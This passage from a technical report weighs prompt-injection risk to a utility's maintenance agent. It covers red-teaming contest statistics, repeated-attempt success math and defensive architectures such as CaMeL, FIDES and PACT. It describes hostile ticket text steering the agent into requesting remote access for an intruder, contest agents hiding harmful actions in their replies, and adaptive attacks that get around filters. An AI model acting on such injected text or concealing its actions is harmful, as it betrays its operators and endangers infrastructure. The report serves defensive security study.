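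In a typical pairing, the user asks for a summary of unread emails and the attacker wants the calendar sent to an outside server. The hostile text is in realistic content, such as the body of one of the emails. When the agent has finished, ordinary code runs fixed checks on the simulated environment, such as whether an email was sent or money was transferred, to avoid relying on a second language model to judge what happened.

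Each set of runs gets two scores. Usefulness is the share of runs in which the agent completed the user's task, and attack success is the share in which it carried out the attacker's goal. Both are necessary because an agent that refused every request would have a perfect security score but be useless. For the cooling-fan ticket, the usefulness check would look for a correct inspection order, and the attack check would look for a session request that names the intruder's account. A single run can pass both checks, which would be the worst result in practice because the technician would get the expected order and have no reason to look further.

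The benchmark also includes a control in which researchers give the agent the attacker's goal as if it were an honest user's request. If the agent can't carry it out even then, its failure under attack reflects a lack of skill and isn't evidence of resistance. This matters when a utility upgrades its model, because a more capable agent can complete harmful tasks that its predecessor would have failed at.

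A fixed set of attacks becomes less useful as a test as developers improve their models. The original *AgentDojo* paper describes its attacks and defences as relatively simple. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that by July 2026 the company's latest models had saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so the tests could no longer distinguish a good model from a better one. OpenAI responded by training a model, GPT-Red, to search for new attacks.

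A ranking obtained in one setting may not hold in another. *The Surface You Test Is Not the Surface That Breaks* (2026) tests 13 models from six providers in all four AgentDojo settings and compares two attack surfaces, the places where hostile text can enter. For a utility's agent, a retrieved manual and a ticket note would be separate surfaces, and a good score on one would be weak evidence about the other.

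### Public competitions

People find attacks that fixed tests miss. The security company Gray Swan runs public red-teaming competitions, in which participants try to make AI agents misbehave in a simulated environment. NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) has worked on these competitions, and NIST considers such competitions a distinctive way to assess security under attack.

*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the contest of March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios, and over 62,000 attempts succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly on every type of harmful behaviour. Participants could type to the agent directly or plant text in data that it would read. Direct attacks succeeded 5.7% of the time and indirect attacks 27.1%. The gap was wider for actions that the agent's rules prohibited,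 where direct attacks succeeded 4.2% of the time and indirect attacks 36.8%. This last comparison is the most relevant to a utility, because its agent would read tickets from people who never speak to it.

These percentages are much higher than 3.4%, the number of successes divided by the number of attempts. The paper counts success per user session, and a session could presumably contain several attempts. Two reports of the same contest could therefore give correct success rates that differ several-fold.

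The organisers then selected 4,700 strong attacks and replayed them against 19 models, some of which had not been in the contest. One attack broke 20% to 60% of the target behaviours, depending on the model, and ten attacks broke close to 100% for most models. The selected attacks had already succeeded, so these rates describe how often a well-informed attacker could have succeeded by reusing known attacks in mid-2025.

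A later contest, held in late 2025, tested only indirect attacks. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made 271,588 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 succeeded. To succeed, an attack usually had to make the agent carry out a harmful action and give a final reply that concealed it. Software checked the tool calls for the action, and a language model judged whether the reply concealed it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeeded more often against agents that used tools (4.8%) than against agents that wrote code (2.5%).

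The harmful actions were close to what the agent was already doing. In one scenario, the attack required an agent sorting email to mark a message about a contract deadline as read, so that the user would miss it. The attack through the cooling-fan ticket also relies on an action close to the agent's normal work.

The headline rates are too low for a utility because they count an attack as successful only if the agent also conceals it. A request for remote access reaches the shift supervisor whether or not the agent mentions it in its reply to the technician. Counting the harmful action alone, Dziemian and colleagues report success rates of about 16% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 1% to 3% for the more robust models.

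Gray Swan has repeated this contest. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), on a model from the developer Reflection, dates the first round to the last quarter of 2025 and lists further rounds up to August 2026, with scenarios about irreversible harm such as destroyed data and unintended payments. It also describes a three-week public bounty for attacks on production agent harnesses, the software that connects a model to its tools. A production harness is closer than a bare model to what a utility would buy.

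### What developers report about current models

Developers publish a system card for each major model, describing its safety tests. The cards show rapid progress on fixed tests. The Japanese technology site TechFeed reports that Anthropic retired the benchmark built from the spring 2025 contest because its Claude models had almost saturated it. Anthropic developed a replacement with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes, containing 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. On this test, a single attack succeeded 0.5% of the time against Claude Opus 4.8 and 0.2% of the time against Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, the Opus 5 system card also reports no successes in 129 browser scenarios. The real success rate could still be small but above zero, and the assurance case should specify how many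 trials a safety claim needs.

OpenAI's figures show the same gap between direct and indirect attacks as the spring 2025 contest. According to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol failed on about 0.05% of the direct attacks that GPT-Red generated. Indirect attacks succeeded 3.77% of the time on average, about 75 times as often. *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense* (Cross, 2026) implies a 2.87% failure rate on indirect attacks for the newer GPT-6 Sol, but this figure comes from a little-known trade site and deserves caution. A utility that read only the figure for direct attacks would badly underestimate the risk of an agent that works from tickets.

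The result also depends on the agent's environment. VentureBeat reports that Claude Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical interface, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. An agent that has to fill in on-screen forms because an old maintenance system has no other interface may be closer to the second case.

Another VentureBeat article reports on a stronger, automated attacker that adapts to the model's replies. It succeeded against Opus 4.8 on 7.03% of single attempts in a coding environment, and safeguards outside the model cut this to 2.09%. The attack success rate for the same model on the fixed benchmark was 0.5%. The scenarios differ, so the comparison is rough, but a 14-fold difference is too large to ignore. Attackers who adapt to a defence have defeated most published filters, including some whose designers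 had reported that no attack got through.

Safeguards can still make attacks much less likely to succeed. Anthropic tested its browser agent against an internal attacker that combines techniques known to work. Improved safeguards reduced the attack success rate against Opus 4.5 from 8.0% to 1.4%, while the older safeguards had reduced it only to 7.6%. A vendor's assurance that its product "has safeguards" is therefore weak evidence of security without a measured rate.

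Most of these results come from companies testing their own products. Gray Swan's independent Frontier Hazard Tracker, which appeared in December 2026, compares models from many developers by how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attacks. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that the lowest success rates were 2.3% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% for Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL had the highest rate, at 94.3%. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports 64.7% for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

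Nemotron is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own machines. Utilities have a good reason to do this, since it keeps relay settings and site details off other companies' servers. But open-weight models were generally more vulnerable on the tracker. A utility that chooses one to keep its documents private may end up with an agent that is much easier to steer, and would have to compensate with controls outside the model.

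### Why a low rate per attempt is not enough

An attacker who fails can usually try again. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. The chance of at least one success is therefore

P(n) = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With p = 1% and n = 100, this gives 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%, as in the ticket example. With a lower p, it takes more attempts to reach the same probability. At 0.2% per attempt, the rate reported for Opus 5, the probability of at least one success is 18% after a hundred independent attempts and 86% after a thousand.

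An attacker can get a thousand attempts from one hostile line in a manual, because the agent reads the line each time it retrieves the page. If 20 technicians each ask a question that brings up the passage once a week, the agent reads it about a thousand times a year. The model's output can vary between runs, so a passage that fails once may succeed later. Dziemian and colleagues found the reverse when they replayed successful attacks on the same models and some no longer worked.

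Real attempts are not independent, however. To show how much that matters, the table compares published measured rates with the rates that the formula predicts from a single attempt. The measured rates for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*.

| Model and test | One attempt | Number of attempts | Measured | Predicted if independent | Source |
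|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, selected strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.5, selected strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% | The Decoder |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | nearly 100% | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% | TechFeed |
| Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% | TechFeed |

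The measured rate is lower than the prediction in every row, and the gap is large by the hundredth attempt. The likeliest explanation is that scenarios differ in difficulty. Suppose half of them have a success rate of 2% per attempt and the other half can't be broken at all. The average is 1%, for which the formula predicts 63% after a hundred attempts. In fact 87% of the breakable half would fall and none of the rest, which makes 43% overall. In general, if pᵢ is the rate in scenario i and p̄ is the average rate, then

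average of [1 − (1 − pᵢ)ⁿ] ≤ 1 − (1 − p̄)ⁿ

so applying the formula to an average rate overstates how many scenarios eventually break. This is limited comfort to a utility. It has one agent and a handful of tools, and the benchmark doesn't reveal whether its own case belongs to the breakable half. If it does, the risk is 87%, which is worse than the simple formula suggested.

Attempts may also not be independent because attackers learn from their failures, which improves their chances. In the late-2025 contest, successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts for every model. But Dziemian and colleagues note steeper stretches for several models between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, possibly because participants were reusing an effective strategy they had found. For an intruder who gets feedback, p rises with practice. A contractor who can see on the maintenance system what the agent did with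 each ticket would get this feedback, while someone who can only submit fault reports through a web form would get very little.

Detection lowers the intruder's chance of success by limiting the number of attempts, n. If each failed attempt has even a 5% chance of alerting somebody who then closes the intruder's account, the intruder can expect about 20 failures before losing access. If each attempt has a p = 1% chance of success, the chance of succeeding before then is about 17%, compared with 63% for a hundred attempts with no risk of detection. This only holds if somebody checks failed tool calls, and a hostile passage that the model ignores may not produce one.

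If a supplier sells the same agent with the same model to 50 utilities, hostile text that works against one will probably work against many of the others. In the spring 2025 contest, models from the same developer had similar weaknesses. No single utility's test results would reveal this shared risk.

### Comparing models and estimating a rate

The experiments support comparisons between models. In the late-2025 contest, most models faced between 130 and 160 attackers each, and their ranking stayed largely the same throughout. Attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, but none of the attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, an open-weight model, worked on Opus 4.5. Uneven effort by the participants is unlikely to explain such a lopsided pattern, so the models probably differ in robustness.

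A model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it resists attack. Dziemian and colleagues found only a weak correlation between scores on a difficult science test and attack success (r = −0.31), which could be chance because they tested so few models. Model family and training method appeared to matter more. A utility choosing a supplier therefore has reason to ask for indirect-injection test results on the exact model version it will run, and to ask again whenever the supplier changes the version.

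These figures don't show how often a particular utility's agent would fail. Participants could see the whole conversation and knew the exact tool call they had to trigger, which a real intruder would have to work out, so Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn. But the contest lasted only three weeks, had a prize pool of $40,000, and did not allow attacks that build up over several turns. An intruder with months of access to a contractor's account has more time and can write on more than one ticket.

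The subject matter may also change the rate, though these results don't show by how much. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that coding agents did better because the coding scenarios resembled text the models had seen in safety training. Switching procedures and relay bulletins are probably much rarer in that training, and they are full of legitimate commands. Both points suggest a higher rate for a utility's agent, but confirming this would require a test on the utility's own documents.

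Such a test would still measure only whether the model acts on the hostile text, which is one of the five links. Dziemian and colleagues conclude from their results that developers need both better-trained models and defences in the surrounding system, including designs that prevent untrusted text from determining which actions the agent takes.

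## Designs that limit what a misled agent can do

Software around a model can make some harmful tool calls impossible, even when the model has followed hostile text. The evidence for this protection is an argument from the design that, if certain assumptions hold, those calls cannot happen, regardless of how an attacker words the text or how many times they try. The argument supports only the specific security property it was made for, and most of these designs achieve that property by removing something that made the agent useful.

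### Planning before reading

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six design patterns based on one principle. Once an agent has taken in untrusted input, that input must not be able to trigger any action with harmful side effects. The patterns apply this principle to varying degrees, and the table shows how five of them would handle the cooling-fan ticket.

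| Pattern | What the agent does | What a hostile ticket can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks an action from a fixed list and never receives the result | Nothing to the model, which doesn't read the ticket |
| Plan-then-execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before it opens the ticket | Change the values in those calls |
| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each ticket and answers one set question, such as whether the ticket reports a fan fault | Get itself misclassified |
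| Dual LLM | A model without tools reads the ticket, and the planning model handles the result only as a named variable | Corrupt the contents of the variable |
| Code-then-execute | The planning model writes a complete program, which then runs on the ticket | Corrupt the values that the program processes |

The sixth pattern, context minimisation, removes the user's question from the model's input after the model turns it into a query. This limits the damage from a hostile passage that a technician pasted into the question.

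CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues proposed in 2025, is a working code-then-execute design. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, explain its mechanism and test it. At the example utility, it would work like this:

1. A planning model receives the technician's question and the tool descriptions. It writes a program that reads the ticket, looks up the contracted vendor in the asset register, requests a two-hour session for that vendor and creates an inspection order.
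2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It puts the ticket's text in a variable, and the planning model never receives the contents.
3. Where the program needs a summary of the fault, a second model with no tools reads the text and writes the summary into another variable.
4. The interpreter records which sources contributed to each variable.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those records against the utility's security policies.

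The guarantee is called control-flow integrity. The user's question and other trusted information fix the program in advance, including which tools can run and in what order. Untrusted data can determine which existing branch runs, but it can't add a new one. The intruder's line in the ticket therefore can't cause an access request that the program didn't already contain.

An intruder can still change a request that the program already contains. If the planning model's program takes the vendor's account from the ticket, an intruder can put their own account there, and the program will use it in a planned call without violating control-flow integrity. Only a policy in step 5, such as one requiring the account to come from the asset register, would stop this substitution.

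The guarantee also assumes that the technician's question is trustworthy, that the tool descriptions are accurate and that the interpreter has no exploitable faults, and it covers only a single agent. Peters-Gill and colleagues connected three agents, each protected by CaMeL, and asked them to send a colleague a summary of job applicants' records. Hostile text in the database passed into the summary, which became part of the instructions to the messaging agent. That agent then also emailed the records to an outsider. A supplier that sells one agent for reading tickets and another for requesting access could create the same vulnerability. The paper's remedy gives every call between agents separate channels for instructions and data, and the interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on a tool's output.

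The tests used AgentDojo's tasks, adapted for several agents, with 949 attacks per model. The average attack success rate over five models was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL around each agent, and zero with the two-channel version. One model, GPT-5.5, resisted every attack without either version, so the benchmark can't show a benefit for it. The reason to use CaMeL with that model is the guarantee, which would also cover stronger attacks than those in the benchmark.

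### What the separation costs

A planner that can't read a tool's output has to know the output's format in advance. Peters-Gill and colleagues had to document every tool's return format before the agents performed acceptably. Doing this for an old maintenance system that returns free text would take considerable work. On AssetOpsBench, where one agent delegates multi-step professional tasks to four specialists, CaMeL lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models.

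Those tests ran without security policies, so they measure only the usefulness lost to the fixed plan. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reran CaMeL with and without policy checks. Some injections got through without the checks, and turning the checks on stopped every attack but sharply reduced the agent's usefulness. *The Granularity Mismatch in Agent Security* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) introduces a design and reports that it completed 38.1% to 46.4% of AgentDojo tasks on the three strongest models tested, with no successful attacks. This was 8 to 16 percentage points more than CaMeL at the same level of security, which puts CaMeL somewhere between 22% and 38%. Technicians would probably go back to searching the manuals by hand if an agent failed on most requests.

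The designs also differ in how many tokens they use. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapted two of them to agents that operate a computer's screen. The CaMeL version added 1.88 times the undefended agent's tokens. The version of FIDES, a label-based design, added 29.6 times the undefended agent's tokens because it sends the whole history back to the planner at every step.

### Labels that follow the data

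Information-flow control attaches a label to each piece of data and carries the label along to everything derived from it. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, apply it to language-model agents in FIDES. The simplest integrity labels are T for trusted and U for untrusted. Combining two pieces of data joins their labels, written ⊔, and one untrusted ingredient makes the result untrusted:

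T ⊔ T = T, T ⊔ U = U, U ⊔ U = U

Suppose the agent calls a tool f with arguments a₁ to aₙ. Let ℓ_f be the label of the decision to call it and ℓᵢ the label of argument aᵢ. FIDES allows a consequential call only if

ℓ_f ⊔ ℓ₁ ⊔ … ⊔ ℓₙ = T

In the ticket attack, the technician named the transformer, so that argument is labeled T. The vendor account came from the ticket, so it is labeled U. The join of the two labels is U, so the software blocks the request without judging whether the ticket's wording looks hostile. If the agent had taken the account from the asset register, the request would have passed.

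A label can also be the set of everyone who could have written the data. When data are combined, their labels are joined by taking the union. A session length calculated from both the ticket and the maker's bulletin would be labelled with the contractor, the maker and anyone else who could edit either document. This suits a utility better than two levels, because a control engineer's note and a customer's fault report deserve different treatment.

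If a planning model read one untrusted note, everything it wrote afterwards would carry the untrusted label, U. FIDES avoids this by replacing untrusted results with variables, much as CaMeL does, while leaving trusted fields visible. The planner can open a variable, but it is then no longer allowed to make consequential calls.

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, a model from 2024. By their count, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off, and none with the checks on. AgentDojo's own scoring recorded three successes with the checks on, but the researchers examined them and judged that they were not real injections. The checks also came with a drop in completed tasks. The ordinary agent completed 98.8% of banking tasks and 75.0% of office tasks, while FIDES with checks completed 52.5% and 59.0%. The drop was larger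 for banking because the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads in 44% of banking tasks, compared with 5% of office tasks. Handling tickets resembles the banking tasks.

The proof assumes that the labels are correct, the policies are sound, and the user, model and tools are trustworthy. It covers direct flows of confidential data but not what an observer could infer from the order of the agent's calls. It also does not protect against the model's own mistakes.

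Companies rarely let an agent take consequential actions unsupervised, so comparing a protected agent with an unrestricted one may overstate how much protection reduces an agent's usefulness. Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy*, therefore count the tasks that an agent completes without asking a person for approval. With the model o3-mini, an ordinary agent that asked before every consequential action completed 24.3% of tasks on its own, FIDES completed 50.1%, and PRUDENTIA, their successor to FIDES, completed 59.1%. PRUDENTIA's planning model receives the policies in advance and can avoid steps that would break them.

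Labels become more useful when different arguments have different rules. In a work order, the ticket may reasonably supply the description of the fault, but it shouldn't supply the account that gets access. Fan and colleagues give each argument a role, such as *target* for a destination, *selector* for the choice of an object, or *content* for ordinary text. Their monitor, PACT, requires that for each argument value vᵢ

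τ(vᵢ) ≥ τᵢ^min

where τ(vᵢ) is the trust level of the least trusted source behind the value and τᵢ^min is the minimum for that role. They present earlier systems, including FIDES, as making one decision for a whole call. The FIDES paper does in fact describe a policy that demands a trusted recipient but permits an untrusted message, although the policies in its evaluation didn't check arguments.

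Someone has to assign the roles correctly. When PACT's software assigned them automatically for 20 real tools, it got 87.1% of roles and 77.4% of sources right. The example utility has only five tools, so it should probably write the rules by hand.

### Splitting the agent in two

A cruder rule, which needs no labels, is that one agent should not combine untrusted input, access to sensitive systems or data, and the power to act. Security engineers sometimes call this the rule of two, because an agent may have any two of the three. An agent that reads tickets and confidential records but can't change or send anything can still give a bad answer, but a person has to act on it. If an agent can act on sensitive systems but reads only controlled documents, nobody can mislead it by writing a ticket.

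The example agent has all three. The utility could split it into a reader, which opens tickets and has no other tools, and an actor, which calls the tools and never receives ticket text. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, written by the Australian Signals Directorate with agencies from four other countries, recommends separating roles in this way, with clear boundaries between them.

The split achieves little if the reader hands the actor a paragraph of free text. *SPA* (2026), which describes another plan-first design, states formally that text keeps the low integrity of its source even after passing through an isolated model. The reader should therefore fill in a form with fixed choices. A choice among n options carries at most log₂ n bits, so a list of 16 fault codes passes on no more than 4 bits from the ticket. An intruder could select the wrong code but could not name a vendor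 account. FIDES applies the same idea in its labels, so a policy can accept a yes-or-no answer from an untrusted source while rejecting free text. The drawback is that the actor never learns anything the form has no field for, such as a contractor's remark that the alarm returns only on humid mornings.

### Whose permission the call uses

All five tools at the example utility run under one service account. The Australian Signals Directorate's guidance recommends giving each agent its own identity and cryptographic keys. Staff can then see in the log which agent acted, and can disable one agent without affecting the others. But a separate identity doesn't stop a bad request unless the agent's permissions are narrow.

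The requester's rights should therefore limit the agent's. In the notation used earlier for the confused deputy, the access system should allow a call only if

(user, resource) ∈ R and (agent, resource) ∈ R

The agent can then do only what both its own short list of permissions and the user's permissions allow, so the technician gains no extra access by going through it. For a ticket that the agent processes overnight, the test would treat whoever wrote the text as the user. This applies the rule David C cites, that an agent's privileges should drop to those of the text's author. The test doesn't catch an intruder who has stolen the login of someone with the relevant permission.

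The access system also has to check an agent's permissions at every call. The guidance warns that if software checks them only at start-up, an attacker can exploit an old approval. For example, if an agent starts at eight and a contractor's contract ends at noon, the contractor could still get a session at one o'clock.

*ToolFence* (2026) describes a more precise permission, which names a tool, an effect, the permitted parameter values and a budget. The system issues it for one task, and a monitor checks every call against it. For the cooling-fan job, the permission might allow the contracted vendor one session of at most two hours to read this transformer's settings under this work order. The intruder's request names the right tool and asset, but the monitor would reject it because the account is wrong and 48 hours exceeds the limit. An earlier approval for another job wouldn't authorize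 the request either.

A credential that expires after two hours also limits what someone who steals it can do. But the values in the permission have to come from the work order, the contract register and a fixed maximum duration. If an agent drafted the permission after reading the ticket, it could be misled into entering the intruder's account, and every later check would pass.

Finally, the identity that requests an action must be unable to approve it. At the example utility, automatic release breaks this rule for routine inspections, and the simplest fix is to turn it off for the agent's orders. A supervisor then has to approve each one, and how much protection this adds depends on how carefully supervisors check. Rafy points out that none of these permissions establishes whether an authorised action is physically safe, which has to be checked by gates that calculate its effect on the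 network.

### What a signed manual proves

Digital signatures can protect the manuals. The maker's software computes a hash h = H(d) of the document d, a short value that changes completely if a single digit changes. It then signs the hash with a private key. The utility computes the hash of the file it received and uses the maker's public key to check the signature:

Verify(public key, H(d), signature) = true

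If the private key has stayed secret and the utility has the genuine public key, a successful check proves that whoever held the private key signed exactly this file. If someone changed the 60 in the signed bulletin to 80 in a mailbox or on a file server, the check would fail. If the maker's engineer typed 80 by mistake, or an intruder edited the draft before the maker signed it, the check would still succeed, because it doesn't test whether the content is correct.

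A signature doesn't prove that everything in the document came from the signer. *Intent-Conditioned Argument Mediation for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) tested 40 attacks in which a trusted document contained a block of outside text. A check based only on the document's source let all 40 through. A bulletin that reproduces customers' comments or a subcontractor's appendix could carry an attack in the same way.

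A manufacturer's signature leaves two practical gaps. It stays valid after a revision is superseded, so the utility also needs a list of current revisions and has to remove old ones from the document store. It also covers only the whole file, so it doesn't protect the indexed passages from someone with an administrator's login. To close this second gap, the utility should allow only one indexing program to write to the store. The program would check each file's signature and revision, cut the file into passages, and save a hash of every passage somewhere that the store's administrators can't edit. The retrieval software would recompute the hash before giving a passage to the model. This guarantees that the model reads what the indexing program approved, but urgent bulletins would take somewhat longer to become searchable.

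Tickets can't go through this process, so they belong in a separate store that only the reader can open. This keeps an old contractor's note from appearing beside a manual page as though the two were equally authoritative.

Each answer should also show its sources. A technician would treat "maker's bulletin, revision 4, signature valid" differently from "ticket note, contractor login, not reviewed". The software must take these labels from its own records, not from the passage itself. *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026) shows that outside content can imitate trusted details, such as an author's name and role, well enough for a model to accept them.

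The table sets these measures against the five links in the chain and the two attacks on the transformer.

| Measure | Link it can break | Intruder's line in the ticket | Altered limit in the bulletin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ticket quarantine and fixed form | 2: text enters the model's input | Keeps the line away from the model that calls tools | No effect |
| Plan fixed in advance | 3: the model acts on the text | Prevents new calls, but not changed values in planned calls | No effect |
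| Labels with rules for each argument | 4: the system accepts the call | Blocks a vendor account taken from the ticket | No effect if the bulletin counts as trusted |
| Permission for one asset and one work order | 4: the system accepts the call | Blocks the wrong account and the longer session | No effect, since the asset and order are right |
| No automatic release | 5: nobody stops the request | No change, since a supervisor already approves access | Gives a supervisor a chance to object |
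| Signed files and passage hashes | 1 and 2: text gets into a source and then the input | No effect, since nobody signs tickets | Catches a change made after signing |
| Source labels on answers | 5: nobody stops the request | May prompt a technician to question the account | Makes the false limit look well supported |

### When the ticket has to choose the asset

The technician in the example named the transformer, which gave the agent a trusted value for the most important argument. An agent that works through a queue of tickets has to get the name of the faulty pump or transformer from the ticket, which is untrusted. A rule against untrusted data in the asset field would therefore stop it from creating any work orders.

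In one AgentDojo banking task, the user asks the agent to pay a bill according to the instructions in a file. FIDES blocks such tasks by design, and CaMeL's threat model excludes them. *The LLMbda Calculus* describes a related case in which the user told the agent to follow a file's instructions precisely. CaMeL's planning model wrote a program with a branch for every tool, and the file's contents determined which branches ran. The plan stayed formally fixed, but without policy checks, an attacker who could edit the file controlled the agent.

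The same paper compares four independently built systems and finds that they leave much the same cases unsolved. It concludes that these cases mark a limit of information-flow defences in general. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) blocks all but one AgentDojo injection without separating the planner from the reader. In the case it failed, the agent booked the right hotel but quoted reviews that recommended a rival. At a utility, an agent that quotes a ticket accurately can pass a false claim to a technician, who may act on it.

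PRUDENTIA lets a person endorse a piece of untrusted data once, after which the agent treats it as trusted. For an email with ten tasks, this replaces ten approvals with one. However, a person who endorsed a whole ticket would also endorse the intruder's line about the vendor account. The utility would do better to ask the person to endorse only the asset number.

The utility could also let the ticket propose an asset and have trusted software confirm it. PACT permits this kind of exception, in which an approved procedure certifies a value for one role only. For the cooling-fan ticket, the procedure might check that the asset exists, that the ticket's author works on it, and that the monitoring system shows an open alarm there. For illustration, suppose the utility has 3,000 transformers and 12 have open alarms. An intruder with a stolen login who could have sent a crew to any of the 3,000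 can now choose only among those 12, or fewer if the login covers one district. The check has to use the alarm's status signal, since an attacker may be able to write the text beside it.

Even with these limits, an intruder can still decide which of 12 real faults a crew visits first, and could use that to keep the crew away from somewhere else. A contractor can already do much the same by phoning in a false report, so it seems reasonable to aim for an agent that gives the writer of a ticket no more power than the old procedure did.

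### Why false content passes

A program that follows the bulletin correctly might create an in-service inspection order if the transformer's load is below the limit for running without fans, and otherwise propose a switching step to isolate it. The planning model writes both branches before any document is opened. With the altered limit of 80% and a load of 72%, the program creates the inspection order. Control-flow integrity still holds, because the false limit only affected which of the existing branches ran.

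The labels don't block the request either. The bulletin comes from an approved source, so its limit carries T, and joining it with a trusted load reading gives T. The utility could label every vendor document untrusted, but then no limit from any manual could influence a work order, and the agent would lose most of its usefulness. Restricting the answer to a few bits doesn't help, because the dangerous answer, whether the inspection can go ahead in service, is a single bit. The request also passes the task-bound permission check, since it names the right transformer, the right crew and a real job.

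All these checks cover where a value came from and what it may control, but not whether it is true, and some of the papers state this limit. Fan and colleagues exclude harmful content in a permitted field from PACT's guarantee. In the work on data injection, fixing the plan or using two models doesn't stop forged data, and tracking data flows stops it only with fine-grained policies. Even those policies need some sign that the data came from the wrong place, so they can't catch an error in data the maker has signed.

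The utility must therefore rely mostly on document controls to catch the altered bulletin, which they do if someone changed it after signing. If the figure was wrong from the start, the utility needs a limit from a source other than the bulletin. Its engineers could enter each transformer's rating without fans, which the nameplate normally gives, into the maintenance system. The system would then refuse any request to inspect a transformer in service with its fans off if the load is above that rating. Entering the ratings takes an engineer's time for every unit, but neither the agent nor the bulletin can change them.

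## Experiments in simulated grids and control rooms

A maintenance system that refuses in-service inspections above a fixed load is a simple gate. For power networks, researchers have built more elaborate gates that calculate what a proposed command would do before anyone carries it out. They test these gates in simulators, where unsafe commands harm nobody and the researchers know which commands were unsafe. The gates work well when their network data are accurate but can fail almost completely when someone has falsified the data.

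### Calculating the effect of a command

Rafy designed TwinGridShield, published in August 2026, for an agent that sends commands to a transmission network. The agent has no login for the control system, so every command has to go through TwinGridShield's gate. The agent can propose to change a generator's output, open a line, cut part of the load at one bus (a point where lines, generators or customers connect), or do nothing. The gate first checks the command's format, for example that the line exists and the number is within its permitted range. It then applies the command to a copy of the network's current state and calculates the power flow on every line.

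The calculation uses a DC power-flow model. Despite its name, this model describes an alternating-current network, in a simplified form that ignores voltage levels and reactive power. The flow on the line between buses i and j is

f_ij = b_ij (θ_i − θ_j)

where b_ij depends on the line's electrical properties and θ is the phase angle of the voltage at each bus. The flows leaving a bus must add up to the generation there minus the load. Writing this condition for every bus gives a set of linear equations, which a computer solves in under a millisecond for a small network.

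The release rule multiplies two yes-or-no tests:

G(x, a) = 1[a is well formed] × 1[f̂(x, a) ∈ S]

Here x is the current state, a is the command and f̂(x, a) is the state the model predicts after the command. S is the set of safe states, in which the network stays connected, every line and generator stays within its limits, and any load cut stays within a preset limit. If G is 0, the gate blocks the command, lists the limits the command would have broken and refers the case to a human operator.

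Rafy tried four policies on a standard test network with 14 buses, five generators and 20 lines. In 500 trials under simulated attack, a system that executed every proposal released 421 unsafe commands. A system that checked only the format released the same 421, a text filter released 210, and TwinGridShield released none.

In these trials, a random source rather than a language model proposed the commands. Rafy set it to choose an unsafe command 84% of the time under attack, so the figure of 421 in 500 mostly reproduces that setting. The experiment's design guaranteed that the format check would fail, because every unsafe command was well formed. The text filter's score depended on how many simulated attacks contained a phrase it recognised.

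The zero result also needs careful interpretation, because Rafy used the same network model, state and ratings to label commands as unsafe and to decide which ones to release. The gate and the scoring could therefore disagree only if the program had a fault. Rafy presents the result as a check that the software follows its own rule, and treats a separate test with incorrect data as the main evidence on robustness.

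In that test, the gate kept its original model, but the scoring used a network with different loads or lower line ratings. The table gives the share of truly unsafe commands that the gate released.

| Error in the gate's data | 5% error | 10% error | 20% error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load at each bus wrong by a random amount, up to | 1.94% | 4.02% | 5.63% |
| Every true line rating below the recorded one by | 10.24% | 16.85% | 30.09% |

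Random load errors do less damage than overstated ratings because some are too high and others too low, so they partly cancel, while overstated ratings all err in the dangerous direction. The altered bulletin overstates a rating by changing 60 to 80, which leaves the true limit 25% below the recorded one. The gate never blocked a safe command in these tests, so operators would have had no false refusals to make them suspect the data.

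### A gate that shares the agent's data

An attacker can choose which data to falsify, and by how much. Xia tested this case in November 2026 on a feeder, the local network downstream of a substation. Solar panels push up the voltage on their feeder, so on a sunny day with low demand the operator may cap the power they export. Each request in the experiment asked the operator to lift the caps on two to five solar systems. A request was unsafe if granting it would raise the voltage anywhere on the feeder to more than 5% above nominal.

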